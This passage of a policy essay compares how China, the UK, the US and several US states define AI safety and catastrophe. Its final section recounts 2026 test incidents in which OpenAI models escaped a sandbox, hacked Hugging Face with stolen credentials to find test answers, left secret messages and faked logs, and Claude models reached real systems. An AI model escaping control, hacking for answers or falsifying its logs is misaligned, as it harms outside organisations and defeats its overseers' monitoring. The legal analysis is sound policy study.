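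They add that the Catastrophic Conception encourages gatekeeping. If two teams ran similar experiments on today's models, only the team that linked its results to future catastrophes could call its work AI safety. That link depends on a guess that lessons from current models will apply to later ones, and the experiments are equally good without the link.

They therefore recommend that researchers on bias and on catastrophe publish in the same places, that companies not have separate ethics and safety teams, and that politicians hear from both kinds of expert. This advice is sensible, and the first test supports it well.

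The second test is less convincing. If a community can accurately rank projects by the harm they prevent, any further restriction can only make its choices worse, so the test favors the broad conception almost by definition. But real funders cannot measure whether a study of biased lending will prevent more harm than a study of engineered pandemics, and a separate field might protect research whose benefits are large but hard to demonstrate. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also suspect that work on catastrophe will not deserve priority over other work. Somebody who suspects the opposite has a reason to prefer the narrow conception, so the choice between definitions depends partly on the dispute it was supposed to resolve.

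The Safety Conception also relies heavily on the word "harm", which was on Waldron's list. People who disagree about whether a chatbot's offensive joke is a safety problem may agree to define safety as preventing harm and still disagree about whether the joke is harmful. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge in a footnote that AI safety research mostly takes for granted which outcomes are harmful, and that questioning this often falls outside the field.

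### What researchers work on

*AI Safety for Everyone*, a review paper, offers evidence about what the field studies in practice. On November 1, 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of academic papers for work that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, and added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential works. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use. They read the remaining 383 and sorted them by type of risk.

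After noisy data and unusual inputs, the most common risk was a lack of monitoring, which includes models whose workings nobody can inspect. Systems whose designers had misunderstood what was needed ranked next. Less common risks were weak control over a system's behaviour, machines that do something dangerous while learning by trial and error, deliberate attacks, and conditions that change after training. The rarest type, "undesirable behavior", covers machines that rewrite themselves or resist correction, and includes a few papers about AI ending humanity.

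That ranking understates the interest in loss of control, because papers about machines whose goals conflict with people's wishes also appear under weak control. Even so, the review is good evidence that the Catastrophic Conception does not describe most published research. When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms appeared together, they found clusters on trust and accountability, safe learning by trial and error, accurate classification, and defence against attacks. They see close parallels between this research and reliability engineering, control theory and cybersecurity.

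The review offers much less evidence on whether work on discrimination belongs to AI safety. The search had no term for bias or fairness, so the database search would find a paper on biased lending only if it also used one of the three safety words. It would miss researchers who studied discrimination and never called it safety, the people Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to bring into the field. The search also ended less than a year after ChatGPT came out, too early to find much research on how chatbots affect their users.

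### The argument for separate words

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* recommends sharper boundaries, at least between accidents and attacks. Its main illustration is a message from Alice to Bob. Random noise on the line might corrupt the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a number calculated from the text that lets Bob detect errors. The checksum doesn't protect against an attacker who changes the message and calculates a new checksum to match. For that, Alice needs a code based on a secret key that only she and Bob know. Noise and attacks can both leave Bob with a false message, but they require different defences.

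The same reasoning applies to AI. A self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic but easy to hack, and a medical system may protect patients' data well but give biased advice. The paper argues that clear terms would help governments match rules to risks. Under this approach, tests before release would address safety, while cybersecurity standards and incident response plans would address security.

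The distinction helps an engineer choose a defence, but it works less well for classifying harm. Suppose a terrorist asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, and the chatbot explains. The paper defines security as resistance to intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, but the terrorist has only used the system, not attacked it. It defines safety as avoiding unintended harm, but the terrorist intends harm. The paper accepts that misuse often lies where safety and security overlap, and notes that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* treats malicious use as a safety problem. Many researchers ignore the boundary too, since deliberate attacks were one of the eight risks in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of safety research.

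Naming each harm would avoid this difficulty, because a law against helping people make chemical weapons does not need to call the problem safety or security. Researchers would not have to split up either, because a university department can use Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition while a statute names specific harms.

### What a legislator could write

Under Dworkin's distinction, a legislator has two main options. A statute can require AI systems to be "safe" and leave an agency or court to develop its own conception of safety. Or it can set out a conception in the text by listing the harms and stating how large they must be.

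An undefined term can cover harms that nobody foresaw. The 1938 Act did not define "safe", so the FDA could weigh a drug's benefits without waiting for a new law. This worked partly because everyone understood that the subject was patients' health, and Elixir Sulfanilamide had given them a standard example of an unsafe drug. Officials enforcing a general duty to make AI safe would have much less guidance. Under the same wording, one agency head might pursue biased hiring tools and the next only weapons risks. Justice Rehnquist's objection in the benzene case would be stronger here, because Congress would have left open which harms mattered as well as how much risk was too much.

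Under a fixed conception, companies know what they have to do and courts have something definite to enforce. But it doesn't cover anything the legislature left out, and it can outlast the reasons for it. In Dworkin's terms, Congress laid down a conception of safety in the Delaney Clause, so officials were bound by it even after they had a better one.

Legislators can also specify the harm in a statute and let officials set the threshold, as Congress did for most food additives. An AI statute could do this for self-harm by users, discrimination and mass-casualty weapons, with a different burden of proof for each. Officials would then face a narrower but still contested question, such as how much evidence is enough to show that a chatbot does not encourage self-harm. For catastrophes, the legislature might prefer to set the threshold itself, because officials could not correct a lax one after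 seeing the results.

The broad term would still be useful. If Wang is right, the term helps people with different worries work together, which is valuable in a treaty, the name of an institute or the preamble of a law. A legislature that accepts Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument could require an advisory board to include experts on both discrimination and catastrophe. Neither use requires a court to penalize a company for failing to be "safe".

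A legislature that leaves the threshold undefined also needs to say who will set it, or companies may end up judging safety for themselves, as food companies do with ingredients "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS).

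## Safety as control of what AI systems say, 2023 to 2026

China has defined safety for chatbots by listing harms, which mostly concern what chatbots say, and setting a threshold. The UK government is extending a social media law to cover more chatbots. The US government has put conditions on the answers of the models it buys, although it does not call this safety. Such rules can protect people from injury, but they can also let officials decide what people may read.

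### China's 31 risks

China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They cover services offered to the public and require the output of those services to uphold "core socialist values". A company whose service could sway public opinion must assess the service's safety and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Draft technical requirements soon followed, with a list of prohibited content. According to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the list generally matched China's older rules for online content, sometimes in more detail.

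Under an early version of those requirements, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, companies had to submit a safety assessment when they filed. The version now in force is a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but one of its purposes is to support filing, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to file. Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

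The standard's title is hard to translate because *anquan* can mean either safety or security. Its Chinese authors used "security" in their English title, but translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) chose "safety" because the text is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems rather than sabotage. Neither word fits perfectly, since the standard also tells companies to look for hidden backdoors in their models, which is security in the engineer's sense, and its first group of risks includes threats to the state.

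The 31 risks fall into five groups:

- Eight concern "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography, and spreading false and harmful information.
- Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health.
- Five are commercial, such as infringing copyright or disclosing trade secrets.
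- Seven are violations of other people's rights, including defamation, invasion of privacy and endangering someone's physical or mental health.
- Two apply to sensitive services such as medical information and psychological counselling, where an answer can fail by being grossly inaccurate or simply unhelpful.

A chatbot that insulted its users and encouraged a teenager to self-harm would therefore fail on both counts.

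To test a model, a company prepares at least 2,000 questions that might provoke bad answers. At least 50 must deal with each political or discriminatory risk, and at least 20 with each of the other risks. Testers put 1,000 or more of these questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of its answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

A model could do well on that test by refusing to discuss anything sensitive, so the standard adds two more sets of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is asked. The other covers subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent.

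Under these thresholds, a model could pass both tests despite failing every question on one risk. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern subversion, a model that answers all 50 badly fails only 2.5 percent of the set. Likewise, 20 questions on one risk would make up only 4 percent of a refusal test with 500 questions. In practice, a regulator would be very unlikely to accept such a model.

Companies must also check samples of their training data, and may not train on a website or dataset if more than 5 percent of its sample is "illegal and unhealthy". In its introduction to the translation, CSET questions how far officials can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies are competing hard and releasing models quickly.

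The list of 31 risks does not mention weapons of mass destruction or loss of human control. A recipe for a nerve agent might count as content prohibited by law, but a model that gave one could still pass, because a test of 1,000 questions allows a hundred bad answers. A separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, discusses AI that helps people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and AI that escapes human control. Chinese officials issued it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. It is guidance and has no pass rate, so China's most precise test of *anquan* still mainly concerns content.

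### Chatbots under the UK's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act became law on October 26, 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit. It mainly covers search engines and services where users share content with one another. These services must reduce the risk of illegal activity and remove illegal content (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from harmful material, such as posts that promote eating disorders. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act.

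Chatbots fit this scheme badly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if its users cannot interact with one another, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. Such a chatbot could encourage a teenager to self-harm without its developer breaching the Act, but the Act might apply if the chatbot had searched the web for the same answer. Merrill objected to similar arbitrariness in American food law.

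The gap became a public issue because of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok's account on the social network X to create and share sexual images of real people, including children. According to Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts from December 25 to January 1 that mentioned Grok. The group found that 53 percent of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and 81 percent of those showed people who appeared to be women.

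Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports that Musk accused the UK of wanting to suppress free speech.

Ofcom could investigate how the images spread on X, because X is a social network, but it could not investigate xAI for illegal images created in the separate Grok service. For that service, it could only consider whether xAI was using proper age checks to keep children from pornography. On February 6 it became a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. A user could then be prosecuted for making such an image with a tool whose developer had no duty under the Act to prevent it.

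The investigation was still open at its last update, on October 14. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that the regulator had separately found that accounts that had not proved their age could sometimes reach pornography. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom set aside the questions about children without findings. It is now concentrating on whether X did enough about illegal content. If it decides that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok was still making sexualized images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented.

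Parliament has changed the law in the meantime. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, requires companies to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint and stop people from uploading them again. The Act also creates an offence covering AI models optimized to produce child sexual abuse material, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

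Parliament gave ministers the power to make rules for chatbots instead of writing them itself. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister amend almost any part of the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content or the use of AI to commit certain serious crimes. Ministers could extend the Online Safety Act to every chatbot, but they cannot change its definition of "harm", which covers physical and psychological harm, so Parliament kept some control over definitions. Ministers also cannot use this power to cover chatbot answers that are legal but bad for children, such as some advice on extreme dieting.

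The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) argues that ministers need to move quickly as the technology changes, and that they could not write detailed duties before consulting people and gathering evidence. A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* objected to using such wide-ranging powers for this purpose. The objection has some force because, although both Houses of Parliament must approve any regulations, they ordinarily cannot amend them. Ministers must report on their progress by December 31, 2026, unless they publish draft regulations first. The gap remains until regulations take effect, and closing it would be a job for Ofcom, not the AI Security Institute, which does not focus on bias or free speech.

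### The warning about "woke AI"

In the United States, people had worried for some time that defining AI safety broadly would make it a partisan issue. In March 2024 a committee that advised the White House on AI discussed what the term should cover. Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, on the news site Semafor, that one attendee feared combining content moderation with work on biological weapons would make conservatives see all of it as "woke AI". Google's Gemini had recently embarrassed the company by depicting America's founding fathers as Black.

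The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair were different projects and needed different names. He also guessed that researchers on bias were broadening the term to "kill anti-extinction efforts", but the article gives no evidence for this. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, thought the confusion benefited people "obsessed with the DEI stuff", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Albergotti agreed that the problems should be kept separate. He pointed out that OSHA protects workers from physical harm, and that nobody asks it to also prevent discrimination or retrain people who lose their jobs.

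Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that the broad meaning came first and that the British had tried to narrow it. Her examples were teenagers' mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers, concerns that she said had some support in both parties. Nelson was right that trust and safety teams had long used "safety" broadly, although *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had set fairness aside in 2016. Her examples also show that a broad definition need not be partisan. The argument over Gemini was about how a model should portray race, which is much more divisive than fraud.

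### The order on federal purchasing

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on July 23, 2025. It told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model must answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model must not manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

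The attendee's fear had therefore come true, at least for the label. But the broad definition of safety may not have been to blame. The administration was attacking DEI programmes throughout the government, so it would probably have objected to images like Gemini's whatever Google had called the policy behind them.

Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, gave agencies their instructions in December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (Axios, 2025) notes that the word "woke" appears only in the title of Trump's order, and that the guidance resembles ordinary rules for high-risk contracts. The guidance also encourages agencies to apply the principles to image and voice tools.

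MeriTalk reports that agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. New contracts must include the two principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable. Employees must have a way to report a model that breaks the rules. Sellers must provide enough information to show that they comply. CDO Magazine says this may include summaries of a model's training and its evaluation scores. Agencies should not ask for the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A seller that does not comply risks losing the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* notes that the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the Office of Management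 and Budget extends it.

Critics say the order is itself a content rule because it names the ideas that a model must not favour. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accused the White House of pressuring companies to make their models fit its own ideology. The wording supports this criticism, since the order gives DEI as its example of a dogma but no conservative example. Neutrality is also hard to define. If a developer corrects a model that always draws doctors as men, officials might disagree about whether the change removes a bias or adds one.

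The order is milder in practice than its title suggests. It does not stop anyone from selling a "woke" model to the public. PolicyRisk explains that a company can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing any ideological judgments, for example in the standing instructions it gives the model. A developer could apparently keep a policy on diverse images if it disclosed the policy to the government. But a company that wants federal contracts and sells much the same model to everyone may decide it is safer to drop the policy.

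### What the First Amendment allows

The US Constitution prevents Congress from copying most of China's list. Insulting a racial group or harming the national image is generally legal in the United States, and so is much false information. The government can punish a few kinds of speech, including real threats and sexual images of real children. Laws against fake intimate images also have a fairly strong constitutional basis because they protect an identifiable person. In May 2025 the Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including images made with AI, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. American and British law on this subject are now quite similar.

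The First Amendment also limits what the government can do about moderation it considers biased. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reviewed Florida and Texas laws restricting how social media companies moderate posts. It returned both cases to the lower courts, but a majority reasoned that choosing which posts to show can be expression, and that a state may not interfere with that expression "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". A law requiring every chatbot to be ideologically neutral would face the same objection.

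It is unclear how far this reasoning protects a chatbot, because nobody at the company chooses each answer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in the *Moody* case, asking whether a platform is still expressing itself if it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. A developer's written policy on how its model should discuss race seems easier to defend as expression than any one answer the model gives.

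Trump's order avoids much of this difficulty because it concerns purchases. The government can choose tools for its own staff, much as it can choose what to publish on its websites. But in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made certain groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive federal money for fighting AIDS. The Court reasoned that the government could decide which activities to pay for, but could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the funded programme. The order is probably legally secure while it covers only models that agencies use. It would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge if officials punished a company for the answers its chatbot gave to the public.

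### Protection or censorship

Supporters of content rules can point to people who have been hurt. A woman is harmed when a stranger turns her photograph into a sexual image, even though the result is only a picture. Parents suing chatbot companies over self-harm also object to what the chatbots said. Musk's free-speech argument is weak in the Grok case because the UK rules at issue concerned images that were already illegal to share.

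The argument for calling such rules censorship is much stronger in China. China's standard protects privacy and mental health, but it also protects the "national image", and one pass rate covers them all. A company that reports a safety score of 95 percent is partly reporting how well its model avoids forbidden political opinions. The score alone does not show how much of it reflects protection from injury.

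People's judgment of moderation also depends on whose speech is at stake. In the podcast *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025), Sullivan, who runs an association for trust and safety work, observes that people tend to call moderation censorship when it removes things they like and essential when it removes things they don't. Trump's order fits his description, since its supporters saw companies' policies on diversity as political interference and its critics said the same of the order.

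A reasonable way to separate the two is to ask who is injured. A rule against sexual images of real people protects identifiable people, whereas a rule against harming the national image protects the government from criticism. Discrimination is harder to place. Under China's standard, a chatbot commits age discrimination if it advises an employer to reject older applicants or if it tells a tasteless joke about old age. The advice can keep someone from getting a job, but the joke might injure nobody in particular.

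Ravi Iyer, who worked on moderation at Meta, also gives a practical reason to doubt lists. His team could reduce violations of its hate speech policy to low numbers because the company had defined what counted as a violation, but users still reported harm that the policy did not cover. For example, people often stirred up hatred by publicizing a real crime committed by one member of a group. Iyer would rather ask users whether they have been bullied than count the posts that break a bullying policy. He also favours design changes, such as limiting how many strangers a new account can contact, because they prevent harm without anyone judging each message.

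His criticism applies to China's 90 percent pass rate, which measures answers to prepared questions, not what happens to users. A chatbot could encourage a teenager's despair over several weeks without giving any answer that a tester would mark as a failure. Surveys also miss harms that users do not notice, such as subtly biased answers.

### The three systems compared

| | Harms covered | Threshold | Burden of proof | Decider |
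|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2025 standard | 31 risks, from subversion to discrimination and harm to health | At least 90 percent of tested answers free of all risks; limits on refusing too little or too much | Company, through an assessment when it files | The internet regulator, relying partly on the company's own tests |
| UK Online Safety Act | Illegal content; for children, some legal content too | "Proportionate" measures, with no pass rate | Company must assess its risks; Ofcom must show a breach | Ofcom; a court if Ofcom wants to block a service |
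| US order on federal purchasing | Inaccurate or ideologically slanted answers from models the government buys | No deliberate ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can see them | Seller, through documents | Each agency that buys a model |

China has the most precise threshold, but companies prepare many of the questions used to judge whether they meet it. Ofcom has more freedom to examine how a whole service works and can force a company to hand over information. But it has to prove its case, and nine months after opening the Grok investigation it had not issued even a provisional decision. American agencies can act faster because they only have to decide what to buy, but their decisions protect the government as a customer, not the public.

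None of these rules provides compensation for people hurt by a chatbot. Woodhouse notes that Ofcom cannot resolve individual complaints, although it can use them as evidence about a service.

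## Laws that define catastrophe by numbers, 2024 to 2026

China's chatbot standard measures safety by the share of acceptable answers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about the worst harms AI models might cause, which they define by the number of casualties and the dollar amount of damage. In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests. California officials concluded that the state's law did not require OpenAI to report the incident involving its models.

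### The bill California rejected

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was meant to prevent "critical harm" from AI, which could take four forms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them
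- mass casualties or the same amount of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm involving other software if the model had not materially contributed.

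California's SB 1047 would have covered developers that trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some that spent over $10 million adapting one. Before training, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and from 2026 it would have needed an annual outside audit.

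If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to the public, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. A court would have decided whether the developer had taken "reasonable care", partly by comparing its protocol with those of companies with similar models, so following its own lax protocol would not have been enough to protect a developer.

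Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Eight of the state's members of Congress had written to him calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Newsom's objection that covering only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security".

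### What changed in SB 53

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to the California State Assembly. The law's findings do not explain the choice of 50.

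In the text reproduced by AGORA, the incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's list of harms is narrower than SB 1047's. A hacker who follows a model's instructions to shut down a power grid is supervising the attack, so the attack would probably not count under SB 53, however many people died. SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's clause on comparable harms. It adds an exclusion for lawful federal government activity and does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

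SB 53 dropped the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, the shutdown requirement and the audits. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must instead publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

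### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended text on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

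The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts.

New York added some requirements of its own. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement identifying its owners and contacts. Filing registers the developer but doesn't require anyone to review the model. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and may write rules, including extra reporting requirements. The attorney general can sue developers that fail to publish documents, report incidents or follow their own frameworks.

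Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. He blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reports. The act also uses California's definition of catastrophe, and it adds annual independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require them. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers have until 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

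| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, amended 2026) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | "Mass casualties" or $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Causes | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks on infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited oversight; comparable harms | Expert help with weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks and four crimes by an unsupervised model; evading control | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
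| Exclusions | Information available elsewhere; harm to which the model did not materially contribute | Similar, plus lawful federal activity and losses in share value | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing; some that adapt such models | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53, except academic research at New York colleges | Same as SB 53 |
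| Main duties | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk; shutdown capability; audits | Publish and follow a framework; publish reports on new models | Same as SB 53, plus registration | Same as New York, plus audits |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
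| Decider | A court | The developer on acceptable risk; a court on compliance | Same as SB 53, but a state office can add reporting rules | Same as SB 53, with an auditor reporting on compliance |

The Illinois penalties are those in the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is the version one chamber sends to the other. New York and Illinois also bar private lawsuits under these laws, so an injured person could not use them to seek compensation.

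### Fifty-one deaths or sixty

If a terrorist used expert help from a frontier model to make a nerve agent, then released it in a railway station and killed 51 people, the attack would meet the definition in all three states. The developer would have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it in California, and within 72 hours in New York or Illinois once their laws are in force. Serious injuries count as well as deaths, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would also meet the definition, but 50 deaths with nobody else seriously hurt probably would not.

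The type of weapon also matters. If the terrorist had built an ordinary bomb with the model's help, 51 deaths would not count as a catastrophe, because the laws do not list conventional explosives and a person directed the attack.

Now suppose that a chatbot encourages 60 users to kill themselves, in 60 separate conversations over a year, and all of them do. More people have died, but the definition does not cover them. Encouraging suicide is not among the listed causes, and the deaths did not result from a "single incident", since each conversation led to one death.

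The phrase can exclude deaths by itself. If the model helped 60 murderers make a nerve agent and each killed one person, every death would have a listed cause, but there would be 60 incidents with one death each, well below the threshold.

A lawyer for the state might reply that releasing a defective model was the single incident that led to all 60 deaths. The laws do not define "incident", so a court could accept this argument. But they refer to an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, which fits a conversation better than a release.

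SB 1047 might have covered the suicides, since it had no single-incident requirement. Encouraging someone to commit suicide is a felony in California, and the bill included conduct by a loosely supervised model that would be a crime if a person did it. The outcome would have depended on whether a court considered 60 scattered deaths to be "mass casualties", and developers would surely have argued that the phrase meant one disaster.

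The same definition also determines what a developer must do before anyone dies. Under SB 53, a safety framework only has to cover catastrophic risks, so it can leave out suicide. Families can still sue under other laws, and some states have passed separate laws on companion chatbots.

The single-incident rule is a particular problem for reporting because it excludes harms that only the developer may be able to detect. Sixty suicides in different places might look unrelated to everyone except the company with records of the conversations, whereas a nerve agent attack would quickly be on the news whether or not the developer reported it.

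### The 2026 break-ins

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, reported that an attacker had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions against its systems within hours. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its own models had carried out the attack.

KQED reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials, among other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI realized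 that its test had caused it.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The company later identified a fourth case. In a September assessment, Anthropic explained that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet.

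Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions on real systems. Meta also disclosed a break-in by one of its models.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the companies' break-ins triggered SB 53. At an August 10 hearing, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law, testified that OpenAI's case "did not meet the threshold".

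SB 53 requires a report of a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

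OpenAI's models evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without supervision, both of which are part of the law's definition of catastrophic risk. But nobody reported any deaths or injuries, or damage close to $1 billion, which rules out every kind of incident under the law except deception.

The law's exclusion applies only to deception, and only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED describes the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found the agents' message board and 700 joined the attack.

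One can therefore reasonably argue that OpenAI did have to report the deception, if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR's report came out in late August, after the official had testified. The argument looks weaker for the four Claude cases, because a setup mistake had already connected those models to the internet, so they did not need to deceive anyone to reach it.

The companies published their own accounts, and OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities. Neither step counts as a report under SB 53. If a company also reported voluntarily to the state, the public might not know, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office will publish anonymized summaries starting in 2027.

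Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered OpenAI's case. He has an interest in defending his bill, but its text supports him. It would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" through a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, or through a critical failure of controls, even if nobody was hurt. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the State Senate, had a similar definition, which the state replaced with California's. A similar break-in in 2027 might therefore go unreported in all three states unless New York's new office adds a rule to cover it.

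SB 53 may still apply to the break-ins through the framework it requires, which must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from models that get around oversight during internal use. California could penalize OpenAI for breaking its own framework even if OpenAI had no duty to report the break-ins. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation.

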